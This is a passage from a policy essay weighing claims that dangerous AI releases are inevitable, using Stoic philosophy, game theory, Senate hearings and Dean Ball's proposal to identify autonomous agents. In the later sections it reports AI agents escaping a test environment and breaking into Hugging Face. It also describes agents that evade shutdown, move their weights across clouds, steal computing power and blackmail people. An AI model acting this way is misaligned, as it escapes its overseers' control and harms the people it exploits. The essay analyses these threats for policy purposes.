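A careful developer may still weaken its rivals indirectly by winning revenue and good researchers that would otherwise have gone to them. It can also show governments which safeguards are practical. But it may help its rivals if they train on its outputs or raise more money to catch up. Nobody has established which effect is larger.

George would also do the work more slowly than his rival. A careful company that races as fast as it can cannot use this part of the argument. It might answer that it has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, which may be true. But then it should explain what it will do with that influence and when it would be willing to slow down.

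A company that sincerely believes it is the most responsible developer should be prepared to accept that a rival should build the technology instead if that rival proves more careful. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values, cared about safety, and came close to building human-level AI first. A developer that can't imagine any rival deserving such help probably isn't judging its rivals or itself very carefully.

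Even when it is true that someone else would release a dangerous model anyway, this supports some releases much better than others. A careful company can earn money, hire good people and advise governments by selling a model without its most dangerous abilities. It can give those abilities only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. To justify releasing them to everyone, the company would have to show that doing so prevents a more careless release, and the evidence is weakest for that step.

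## Fate, Stoic acceptance and self-fulfilling forecasts

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, are the philosophers best known for calm acceptance. They believed that fate determines everything, and their critics argued that this belief made all effort pointless. The Stoics' reply also works against the argument that we should accept dangerous AI releases because nobody can stop the next model.

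### What the Stoics taught about fate

For the Stoics, fate was an unbroken chain of causes, in which each set of causes could have only one result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they identified this chain with the will of Zeus, whom they saw as a rational force present throughout the world. They could therefore accept whatever happened both because it couldn't have happened otherwise and because they believed it was part of a sensible plan. Someone who thinks a commercial race makes AI releases inevitable has only the first reason.

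Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school from about 230 BC, argued that people are responsible for their actions even though fate determines them. If you push a cylinder and a cone down the same slope, the cylinder rolls straight and the cone veers off. The push starts both moving, but how each moves depends on its shape. Similarly, two people can see the same slice of cake and only one will eat it, because they have different characters.

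Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who "take refuge in the inevitable nature of fate", according to a Roman report quoted in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (Hildebrandt, 2022). In an ancient story, Zeno was flogging a slave for theft when the slave protested that he had been fated to steal. Zeno replied that the slave had been fated to be flogged too.

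Competition is a push in Chrysippus's sense. Anthropic and Moonshot both faced it, but Anthropic sold access to a model with safeguards, while Moonshot published its model's weights. Critics of Chrysippus object that nobody chooses their own character, any more than a cylinder chooses its shape. This objection is weaker for a company, because its directors can change its policies. By Zeno's reasoning, determinism is no argument against fines, because if competition causes developers to release dangerous models, the prospect of a fine can cause them not to.

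### The Idle Argument

The critics' best-known objection is the Idle Argument. Cicero set it out in *On Fate*, a work of 44 BC that the website Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English:

1. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
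4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by saying instead that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover. He thinks the argument deserves its name, because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together with the actions that produce them. Laius can't be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and the wrestler Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, if you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor. Chrysippus allowed that some things, such as the day of Socrates' death, might be fixed whatever Socrates did.

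In another ancient example, someone predicts that a boxer called Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a punch. It would be absurd for him to lower his guard because of this prediction, which was based on how well he guards himself. Forecasts about AI can also depend on people's behaviour. Suppose an analyst predicts that a dangerous model will be released next year because no government will try to stop it. A government that cited this forecast as its reason for not trying would be making the same mistake, because the forecast was based on the assumption that it wouldn't try.

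The Idle Argument wrongly treats your chance of recovery as the same whether or not you call a doctor. Suppose recovery is worth 100 to you and the doctor costs 5. If you are fated to recover, you get 95 with the doctor and 100 without. If you aren't, you get −5 with the doctor and 0 without. The argument is tempting because you seem to be 5 better off without the doctor either way. But if the doctor raises your chance of recovery from 50% to 90%, calling one is worth 85 on average (0.9 × 100 − 5), and not calling is worth only 50.

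The philosopher Tad Brennan thinks Chrysippus's reply fails. Bailly reports two of Brennan's objections in his university lecture notes, *Stoicism*. One is that we almost never know that a particular action now is necessary for a later result. The other is that the doctor's visit is no more avoidable than the rest of the chain of events. If you are trapped in a rocket heading for the Sun, it doesn't help to learn that you are also fated to pass Venus on the way.

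Brennan also compares the Idle Argument to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you can take either a box that may contain $1 million or the box and an extra $1,000. Scientists who are very good at predicting people's choices have already filled the box if they predicted that you would leave the $1,000, and left it empty otherwise. Since the million is either there or not, taking the extra money seems to cost nothing, and Brennan thinks being lazy is like taking the $1,000. But the comparison leaves out the important fact that a doctor can cure you, while your choice in the puzzle can't put money into the box.

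Bailly replies to Brennan that we can act on probabilities. Some people die after seeing a doctor, but more recover. And unlike the passenger in the rocket, we don't know our fate. Bailly still thinks the Stoics never refuted the Idle Argument, and that it troubles anyone who believes in determinism. For practical purposes, though, the reply about probabilities seems to be enough. Effort is pointless for the passenger because nothing they do can change the rocket's course. The restrictions of 2026 suggest that AI developers and governments are not in that position.

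Carneades, who led the rival Academy in the second century BC, dropped the Idle Argument and challenged the Stoics with a more direct one. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power; but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still disagree about this, but lawmakers needn't settle it before they vote on an AI bill, just as Carneades and Chrysippus would presumably both have called a doctor when ill, despite their disagreement about fate.

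Alexander of Aphrodisias, writing around AD 200, argued that wrongly believing you have a choice is safer than wrongly believing everything is fated. If everything is fated, believing you have a choice does no damage, since you were always going to act as you did. But if you do have a choice, believing in fate may make you lazy, so that you neglect things you should have done. Hildebrandt considers this more successful than Alexander's other arguments, partly because it works even if we can't tell who is right about fate.

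The same comparison is useful for AI, though trying isn't free. If a restriction could prevent harm worth 50 times its cost, it is worth trying if its chance of success is above 2%. So a government could be 95% sure such a restriction would fail and still have good reason to try it, provided trying doesn't use up money or goodwill it needs for something better.

### What is up to us

Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy around AD 100, begins his *Handbook* by dividing things into those that are up to us and those that are not. He says that our judgements, desires, choices and whatever else is our own doing are up to us, while our bodies, property, reputation and public office are not. He advises people to concentrate on their own conduct and accept everything else.

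For a developer, Stoic acceptance applies to a rival's decision to release a dangerous model but not to the developer's own decision, because releasing a model is something the developer does.

Stoics didn't give up in advance, even on things outside their control. Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that as long as he didn't know what would happen, he would pursue whatever suited his nature, such as health, but if he knew that he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. His acceptance therefore depended on knowing what was fated, and nobody knows that about next year's AI releases.

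Stoic acceptance permits different things depending on a person's role. An onlooker with no influence can be calm about a model that someone has already published, since nobody can recall it, but she can still update her software and vote. A developer can calmly accept that it may lose customers by holding back. This would take unusual calm, because Epictetus counts property among the things that are not up to us, so the developer would have to be calm about its valuation too.

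Epictetus describes how the emperor Vespasian told Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator and Stoic, to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius answered that the emperor could expel him, but that as long as he was a senator he had to attend, and had to say what he thought was right if asked for his opinion. Vespasian eventually had him killed. Helvidius accepted the punishment, which was up to Vespasian, but didn't treat it as a reason to keep quiet. A legislator who expects an AI bill to fail can likewise be calm about the result, but still has to decide how to vote.

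Epictetus's division is less helpful when many people share control. No single senator decides whether the US Senate passes a bill, so each of the hundred could correctly put the outcome among the things to accept. Together they would then have given up on something they could have decided. The same can happen on a company's board, or among researchers who each think the others would carry on without them.

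The philosopher William Irvine has suggested a third category, for things we control only partly. In tennis, for example, he recommends that players aim to play as well as they can, because winning also depends on their opponents. This is good advice for staying calm, but a senator who cares only about voting correctly may neglect the bargaining that wins other votes. Senators would do better to count persuading colleagues as part of their own conduct. Even then, the division is a guide for individuals, and a legislature can't use it to work out what it can achieve.

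### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can affect what happens. Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous discovery, named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or spend another month on its safeguards. The extra month is worth *S* to the developer, because it will have fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. But if a rival releases first, the developer loses *L* in sales. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival will release during that month, waiting is worthwhile when

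*S* > *qL*, or *q* < *S*/*L*

With *S* = 1 and *L* = 4, the developer waits as long as *q* is below 25%.

Suppose there are two such developers, and each sees a 20% chance that the other will release this month. Both wait. Then a respected analyst announces that nobody can stop these releases, and both developers raise their estimates to 30% and release at once. The analyst appears to have been right, and each developer has seen its rival release, so each will start with a higher estimate next time. If the analyst had instead predicted that both would wait, and both had believed it, that forecast would have come true.

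With more developers, one company's attitude can make a large difference, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed for riots and other collective behaviour. Suppose that, of five developers, A releases whatever happens, B releases once one other has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A's release leads to B's, which leads to C's, and soon all five have released. If B instead waited for two others, only A would release. An observer who saw all five release might conclude that nobody could have stopped them, though changing B's mind would have held back four of the models. That would be a big improvement if each model added to the harm, but not if A's model was enough to cause a disaster.

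This mechanism has limits. A forecast can't make a technically impossible capability possible, and it doesn't affect a developer that would release even without rivals. Developers have also seen their competitors release new models every few weeks, so an analyst's forecast of more releases adds little to what they already expect.

The Cold War provides a partial example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force. Both countries had other reasons, and we can't tell how much the false alarm contributed.

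Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the future of AI at Cambridge, applied this concern to AI in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of racing and those of somebody winning. They argued that talk of a race can make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety, even if no race has started. They did not measure how much such talk changes what governments do.

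Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing people's assumptions about technological change. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from sceptics who don't. Some transformationalists think the change is likely, and others think it is certain. To be certain, Fisher and Severini argue, you need confident answers to three questions:

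- Can anyone build an intelligence that isn't biological, and would we recognise it?
- How far ahead can we predict technology?
- Will technological progress continue to be exponential, or will it level off?

Forecasters who expect runaway growth and those who expect growth to level off have both made embarrassing mistakes. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the sceptic Theodore Modis expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

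Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will be "in large part because enough powerful competitors" believe it is. They credit this idea to the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini argue that governments and companies would have more room to influence what happens if they understood how uncertain the forecast was.

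Their argument is plausible, but they don't test it, and some of the technical doubts they report now look mistaken. They cite economists who thought that AI that learns from people would not outperform them, but AI has progressed much faster than that suggests. This doesn't weaken the point about competition, because a race becomes more tempting as the prize looks more achievable.

Governments can also commit themselves to a forecast by spending money or making promises based on it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The researchers found a "lock-in" effect, in which governments need returns on their investments and need to keep the promises they have made. A minister who has told voters that AI will rescue the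 economy will find it awkward to delay the release of the next model.

### Inevitability in the US Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this way of thinking in 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Using thematic analysis, Leach sorted passages of the testimony by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that building it serves American values and interests.

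William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world in an instant. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally testified. Leach presents such ideas as spreading from industry to senators, and Booker may have picked the phrase up from someone else in the industry, but he may also have taken it from everyday English.

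Leach thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes it for granted that AI is inevitable, though Leach admits that Altman never says so. Altman contrasted releasing systems gradually, which gives people and institutions time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and dropping it "on the world all at once". Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system.

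This is a fair reading of that passage. But at the same hearing, Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful models and could take the licences away. Someone who thought nobody could control AI would have no reason to suggest this. He seems to have assumed that companies would keep building AI, but not that they would be free to release whatever they liked.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. According to Leach, Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to conclude that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen.

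The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Blumenthal predicted only that there would be no pause, and people who complain about a lack of law enforcement usually want more of it. Within two months, he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law that included an independent body to license advanced models. His forecast may still have weakened the case for a pause, since a subcommittee chairman's prediction that something won't happen makes it less likely.

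Leach also points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. These claims contradict each other if they are about the same thing, but not if the witnesses meant that the world will get AI whatever Congress does, while strict rules could make American companies lose their lead. In that case, their warning implied that American law could affect who builds AI.

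The study is better evidence of what people said at the hearings than of how much their statements mattered. Leach chose representative quotations and doesn't report how often each theme came up. Leach also counts 21 witnesses when describing the method but 16 when discussing industry's share. Ten of those 16 represented industry, so it isn't surprising that senators often heard its point of view.

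### Learning to like what seems certain

People may start to like an outcome more if they think it is bound to happen. The psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this before the 2000 US presidential election by surveying 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party preference. They varied how likely the survey made a win for George W. Bush or Al Gore seem. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he was their opponent. People without a party preference showed no such pattern. In a second study, students responded similarly to possible changes in their tuition fees, but only when the changes were large enough to matter to them.

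In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin published three studies of real events that people already expected. She compared attitudes just before and just after San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in certain public places, and Donald Trump first became president. In each case, people viewed the new situation more favourably once it had begun. Ontario smokers also remembered their own habits differently. Before the ban, they said they had done about 15% of their smoking in the affected places, but afterwards they put it at about 8%.

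In an earlier experiment, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect, and others that it probably would but might not. The first group viewed the limit more favourably than a comparison group did, and the second viewed it less favourably. Whether people accept or resent a restriction seems to depend on whether they think they might escape it.

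Talk of inevitability might reduce opposition to AI, since these findings suggest that voters who think dangerous releases are certain may look for reasons to welcome them. But none of the experiments was about AI, and an inauguration has a fixed date and one definite result, while AI companies release a series of models whose dates and safeguards people still argue about. The speed-limit experiment gives some reason to expect more opposition if the public thinks a release is only probable, though it was about limits on people's own freedom. Two of Laurin's three events were restrictions, so if a law blocked dangerous models, some of its opponents might soon mind it less.

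Surveys don't yet show how many people think AI's course is fixed, because they tend to measure something slightly different. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. But a person can feel powerless over the software used at work and still think Congress could regulate the companies that make it.

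### Who gains from the claim

Some critics think that people call AI inevitable because doing so helps companies raise money. The political theorist Jodi Dean, writing as jodi7768, makes this charge in *The inevitability fetish*. She argues that companies need billions of dollars to build AI whose uses are still unclear, and that investors are more willing to fund something that is bound to happen. If companies stopped calling AI inevitable, she reasons, they would raise less money, and AI would become less inevitable. Dean also separates three messages that the word tends to combine: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as possible. She notes that death is inevitable too, but hardly anyone concludes that we should spread it as fast as we can.

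The charge predates the current boom. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) accused technological prophets of collecting handsome lecture fees for telling the public what it could not avoid. It gave the refrigerator as an example of a choice that people mistake for a necessity, saying that most household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the electricity industry had influenced consumers decades earlier. It warned that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will be.

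But a claim can be true even if it is useful to the person making it. One reader replied to Dean that people already share AI models for free, and that a single person had created OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. People can check facts like these without trusting a company's fundraising pitch.

Opponents of regulation can make the same charge. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some chief executives who warn about AI want rules that would protect them from new competitors. But a financial interest doesn't make a claim false, whether the claim is that AI is unstoppable or that it needs regulation.

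A speaker's interest affects how much weight the claim deserves as testimony. Suppose an executive would call AI unstoppable 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because saying so helps with investors either way. If you thought the claim was 50% likely beforehand, it should now seem about 53% likely (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). The executive's word barely changes the estimate, so you need other evidence, such as how quickly rivals have caught up in the past. An executive's admission that a release was avoidable would be far more informative, because it would go against the company's interest.

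### Predictions of certain doom

People who fear AI can be as fatalistic as people who promote it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos by Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and found a kind of determinism in all three. Andreessen thinks free markets and technology lead to prosperity. MIRI expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene drastically. DAIR, which concentrates on the harm AI does to marginalised people, expects AI to entrench injustice unless communities resist.

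The comparison is useful, but Oldenburg and Papyshev are too quick to call MIRI's position fatalistic. MIRI asks for an international "off switch" to halt dangerous development. Telling someone that they will die unless they call a doctor is not the Idle Argument, because it gives them a reason to call. DAIR's call for resistance also gives people a reason to act. Three texts are also too few to show what whole movements believe.

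A prediction of doom becomes fatalistic when it no longer allows that people could prevent the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, came close to this in 2022, when he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe and should aim to "die with dignity". Although he had almost given up hope, he still urged people to improve the odds of survival, which was how he measured dignity. Doubling a tiny chance counted as an achievement even if the chance stayed tiny.

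## Whether one can call releases unstoppable and still ask institutions to act

Yudkowsky could tell people to keep trying without contradicting himself, because he thought effort still improved the odds. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House staffer, has a harder position to defend. In *On the Loose*, a personal essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026, he argues that no regulation will keep AI agents from escaping human control, and then asks for a vast new institution to deal with them.

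### Ball's essay

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The ones that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped OpenAI's test environment, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. Ball expects agents that nobody can shut down. He calls them self-sovereign, a term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. She and her co-authors say such an agent must be able to decide for itself what to do, obtain money and computing power, move its weights between cloud providers, and adapt to new circumstances, partly by making its own tools. Ball thinks the best current systems may already have all four abilities.

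Such agents could escape while a company is training or testing them, or after it has deployed them. Someone could also release them on purpose. Ball has met people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to, either as performance art or because they are convinced mere computation can't be unsafe. This goes further than publishing a model's weights, because the person sets the agents running and gives up control of them. But published weights make such a release much easier, since anyone who has downloaded a capable model can try.

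Ball writes that he is "not saying the arrival of self-sovereign AI is a good thing", and he thinks people may one day consider deliberate release a crime, or at least a grave sin. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but that things could still go very badly. However, he calls the arrival of these agents inevitable and says there was probably never a way to avoid it. He concludes that neither a ban on open models nor "any other regulation" will solve the problem, and he finds it plausible that we should want more open-weight models for defense.

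He also thinks a ban on the agents themselves would backfire. Agents that can't work lawfully would turn to crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He proposes an identification system instead:

- An agent that works for someone would carry an identifier tying it to that person, so that everyone it deals with can see whose agent it is.
- People would need identifiers too, but they could still speak anonymously. A website could check that a user is human without learning the user's name.
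- An agent without an owner would have its own identifier. If it committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its money.
- Agents without owners could not buy houses or operate bulldozers, at least not by default.

Ball also considers giving one identifier to a whole family of models. If some agents committed crimes, every unowned copy of the same model could then be blacklisted. He hopes this would give AI systems that build their successors a reason to align them well.

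He says hardly anyone is working on the basics, and he doubts that America has the "institutional fortitude" even to attempt such a system. He expects a project led by the federal government to fail, because the government isn't competent enough and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. A startup or non-profit that doesn't exist yet may build the system instead. He warns that without action, a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible".

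### The inconsistency charge

It is odd to say that American institutions are too weak to restrain a few AI companies and then ask them to identify hundreds of millions of people and an unknown number of agents. Institutions strong enough to do that could presumably restrain the companies too.

The American record on identification adds to this problem for Ball. Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set minimum standards for driving licences, in 2005, but airports began to enforce it only in May 2025. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took Fable 5 off the market within hours. This comparison makes restraint look somewhat easier than it is, since suspending one product for 19 days is much easier than keeping a capability from everyone permanently. Other countries have introduced identification faster than the United States. India issued its first Aadhaar number, a biometric identity number,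 in September 2010 and its billionth in April 2016. But even that took more than five years, and Ball expects self-sovereign agents soon.

One reader replied to Ball that it was outrageous for people at AI companies to call all this inevitable and say they could stop only if someone else made them. Ball doesn't make the second claim. But companies could act alone on one of the dangers he describes, an escape during testing, because each company controls its own test environment. Ball also told Axios that OpenAI, his employer, had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and should have one.

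Ball thinks America needs the system but may be unable to build it. That view is pessimistic but consistent with calling releases unstoppable, since he doesn't predict that institutions will succeed. The charge against him makes more sense as a question about priorities. If political effort is scarce, why spend it on identifying agents rather than on preventing their release?

### Jobs that need everyone and jobs that don't

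Ball's defenders can answer that prevention and adaptation require very different amounts of cooperation. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference in 1983 with an imaginary island called Anarchia. Each islander owns a slice of the island and builds a sea wall along that slice's coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful owner.

Economists call this a weakest-link public good. (A public good is one that benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it.) If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* people, the amount of the good *G* can depend on them in three ways:

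- Weakest link: *G* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- Total effort: *G* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ
- Best shot: *G* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applies these distinctions to problems between countries. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Limiting climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country where it was spreading, Somalia in 1977. Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where countries have to agree not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

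Keeping a dangerous model from the public is close to a weakest-link good, because a single release can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose 20 developers could release such a model, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If 20 hospitals each have a 95% chance of installing a security fix, on average 19 will be safe from that attack, since each hospital's fix protects it even if others don't install theirs. So prevention will probably fail and adaptation will mostly work, even though the developers and hospitals are equally reliable.

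People can consistently believe that institutions are too weak to prevent every release but strong enough to help with the consequences. Similarly, a city that can't prevent earthquakes can still enforce a building code to limit the damage.

Weakest-link problems can sometimes be solved. Countries eradicated smallpox because rich countries helped poor ones pay for the campaign and no government wanted to keep the disease. A developer that profits from releasing a model is a harder case, because it needs a reason to stop rather than help with stopping. Polio is a better comparison for such a developer. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination over rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

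### How many must comply with each proposal

This defence helps Ball only if his proposals can still work when some parties defect. The table applies that test to each proposal, including the two on computing power and synthetic DNA that he mentions while explaining where anonymity should end.

| Proposal | Who has to comply | What happens if a few refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie agents to the people they work for | Agent developers and the services that agents use | Other services can still turn away agents without an identifier |
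| Check that a user is human | Individual websites, and an issuer people trust | Mostly their own users suffer |
| Keep unowned agents from buying land or operating machines | Land registries, manufacturers and owners | The damage is mostly local |
| Blacklist criminal agents | Most businesses that agents want to deal with | Agents earn less but can survive |
| Freeze criminal agents' money | Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | Agents move their money to the firms that refuse |
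| End anonymous access to large-scale computing | Nearly every large cloud provider | Agents rent from the providers that refuse |
| End anonymous orders for synthetic DNA | Every company that makes it | One company can fill a dangerous order |

The proposals in the first three rows fit the defence well. A bank that deals only with identified agents protects its own customers even if other banks are careless. The agents and the services would need a common standard, but agreeing on a standard is one of the easier kinds of cooperation, because once enough firms use it, the rest gain by adopting it.

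Those in the last three rows come much closer to needing everyone's compliance. Computing power probably matters most, because Ball says the cost of running is the only thing intrinsic to AI that keeps agents from copying themselves without limit. A criminal agent needs only one willing provider, so governments would need almost universal compliance to keep it from running anywhere. Ball thinks they could never get that level of compliance for a ban on release. An agent good at hacking might also steal computing power, and then no provider's rules would stop it.

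Partial compliance would still help a lot. If providers with 90% of the world's computing capacity turned away criminal agents, those agents would have to compete for the remaining 10% and would presumably pay more for it. This would reduce the number of criminal agents but not eliminate them.

Rules against release can do a lot of good even if they don't work everywhere. Ball is certain only that some self-sovereign agents will exist. He calls it "deeply unclear" how large their labour market will be, and thinks the amount of crime they commit depends partly on laws and institutions. Suppose there would be 1,000 such agents, and 40% of them would be criminals who each do 1 unit of harm, for a total of 400. An identification system that halves the share of criminals would reduce the total to 200. So would a law, or better containment at the companies, that halves the number of agents. Halving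 both would reduce it to 100.

Ball is right that regulation won't solve the problem if solving it means keeping the number of agents at zero, but his identification system won't meet that standard either.

His warning about the War on Drugs concerns agents that are already loose, so it doesn't settle whether to regulate their release. A law against releasing them would apply to people and companies, who can be found and have something to lose, and it would not push any law-abiding agent into crime. The law would do little to deter a fanatic in a country that doesn't enforce it. Still, someone who expects deliberate release to become a crime should find it hard to dismiss all regulation of release as useless.

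### The time that adaptation needs

A more serious weakness of the defence is that people have to adapt before the harm arrives. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in 2025 about "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. At first only a few companies can afford to build it, but the cost falls until many others can. Toner argued against trying to stop a capability from spreading permanently, because governments would need ever more intrusive controls as it got cheaper. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, for example by improving cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks.

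Jamie Bernardi and colleagues described what such preparation can consist of in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They trace a harm from the development of a capability through its spread and use to the first damage and the wider consequences. Restraint acts on development and spread, and adaptation on what follows. Adaptation can work in three ways:

- *Avoidance* makes harmful use less likely. The police can arrest ransomware gangs.
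- *Defence* keeps harmful use from causing damage. A hospital can patch its software.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. A hospital can restore its records from backups.

Bernardi and colleagues think restraint becomes less feasible as more developers reach the frontier, but they recommend adaptation as a complement to it. Restraint can still help by giving defenders more time to prepare. If defenders need *A* months, rivals catch up after *B* months, and restraint delays them by another *D* months, people are exposed for *A* − *B* − *D* months, or not at all if this is zero or less. With *A* = 18 and *B* = 6, they are exposed for a year without restraint. A restriction that adds three months cuts this to nine months, which shortens the dangerous period by a quarter even though it doesn't prevent the release.

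For patching, *A* can be very long. The Stimson Center pointed out after Mythos Preview that the people who patch software often couldn't keep up with the reports they already had. Suppose an AI model finds 5,000 flaws in widely used software, and the maintainers fix 200 of them in seven months. At that pace, fixing the other 4,800 would take another 14 years.

The danger would shrink faster than the backlog, because maintainers can fix the worst flaws first and attackers never use most known flaws. But a fix has to reach users. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, so publishing a fix can put people in more danger until they have it. Patching is sometimes a weakest-link problem too, because an intruder may need only one unpatched computer to get into a company's network.

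A backlog like this is a less straightforward reason for restraint than it seems. If there are too few maintainers, another month of delay gives each of them only one more month to work. Many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers, and paying them might do more good than a longer restriction. But the two measures help each other, because new maintainers take time to train even when there is funding, and extra time does little for a project that nobody is working on.

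Ball's identification system would take much longer to build than a patch. He asks for it urgently but proposes nothing that would delay the agents it is for. If the agents are coming as soon as he thinks, this is the largest gap in his position.

### Harms that adaptation cannot absorb

Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because people have an impulse and the government responds to it. Reactive government works well for harms that start small and leave people time to learn. After a wave of online fraud, banks change their security checks and legislators hold hearings. The first victims may lose a lot, but the country can adapt.

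A pandemic spreads so fast that a government that waits for an engineered virus to appear before reacting will be too late for many people. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily quick, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had already caused at least three million deaths by the end of the year. Some defences, such as better ventilation and stockpiles of good masks, work against almost any airborne virus, but only if someone has paid for them in advance.

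Other harms are slower but permanent. Ball suggests that agents could search existing datasets for secret affairs or for people who have not told anyone they are gay, and use what they find against the people involved. A blackmailer can be prosecuted and a victim may get compensation, but nobody can make the information secret again. Similarly, nobody can make a model's weights private again after they are published.

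Loss of control could leave people unable to adapt, because all three of Bernardi and colleagues' methods require that people still run the police, the hospitals and the power grid. People can learn from a small incident such as the one at Hugging Face, but after a large enough one they may have no opportunity to apply the lesson. How much this should worry a policymaker depends on how likely loss of control is, and Ball and the AI safety researchers he describes disagree about that.

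Adaptation can also be harmful in itself. An identification system that links most of what people do online to their identity would make it much easier for a government to spy on them. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech for this reason, but he would have to rely on institutions whose competence he doubts. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly worried that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an "autocratic surveillance state". People who reject restraint because it would require too much control also have to count the control that adaptation requires.

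### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei, too, has called AI inevitable while asking institutions to act, and he asked for more restraint as 2026 went on. When his January essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as saying that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He considered the test inevitable but thought humanity could pass it. But he wrote that the prize was so glittering that it was "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all". US policymakers had largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that Anthropic supported.

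In June, Amodei was mostly worried about speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. In a policy framework with the same title, Anthropic recommended that the leading developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. A company can fulfil these duties to test and disclose without slowing down.

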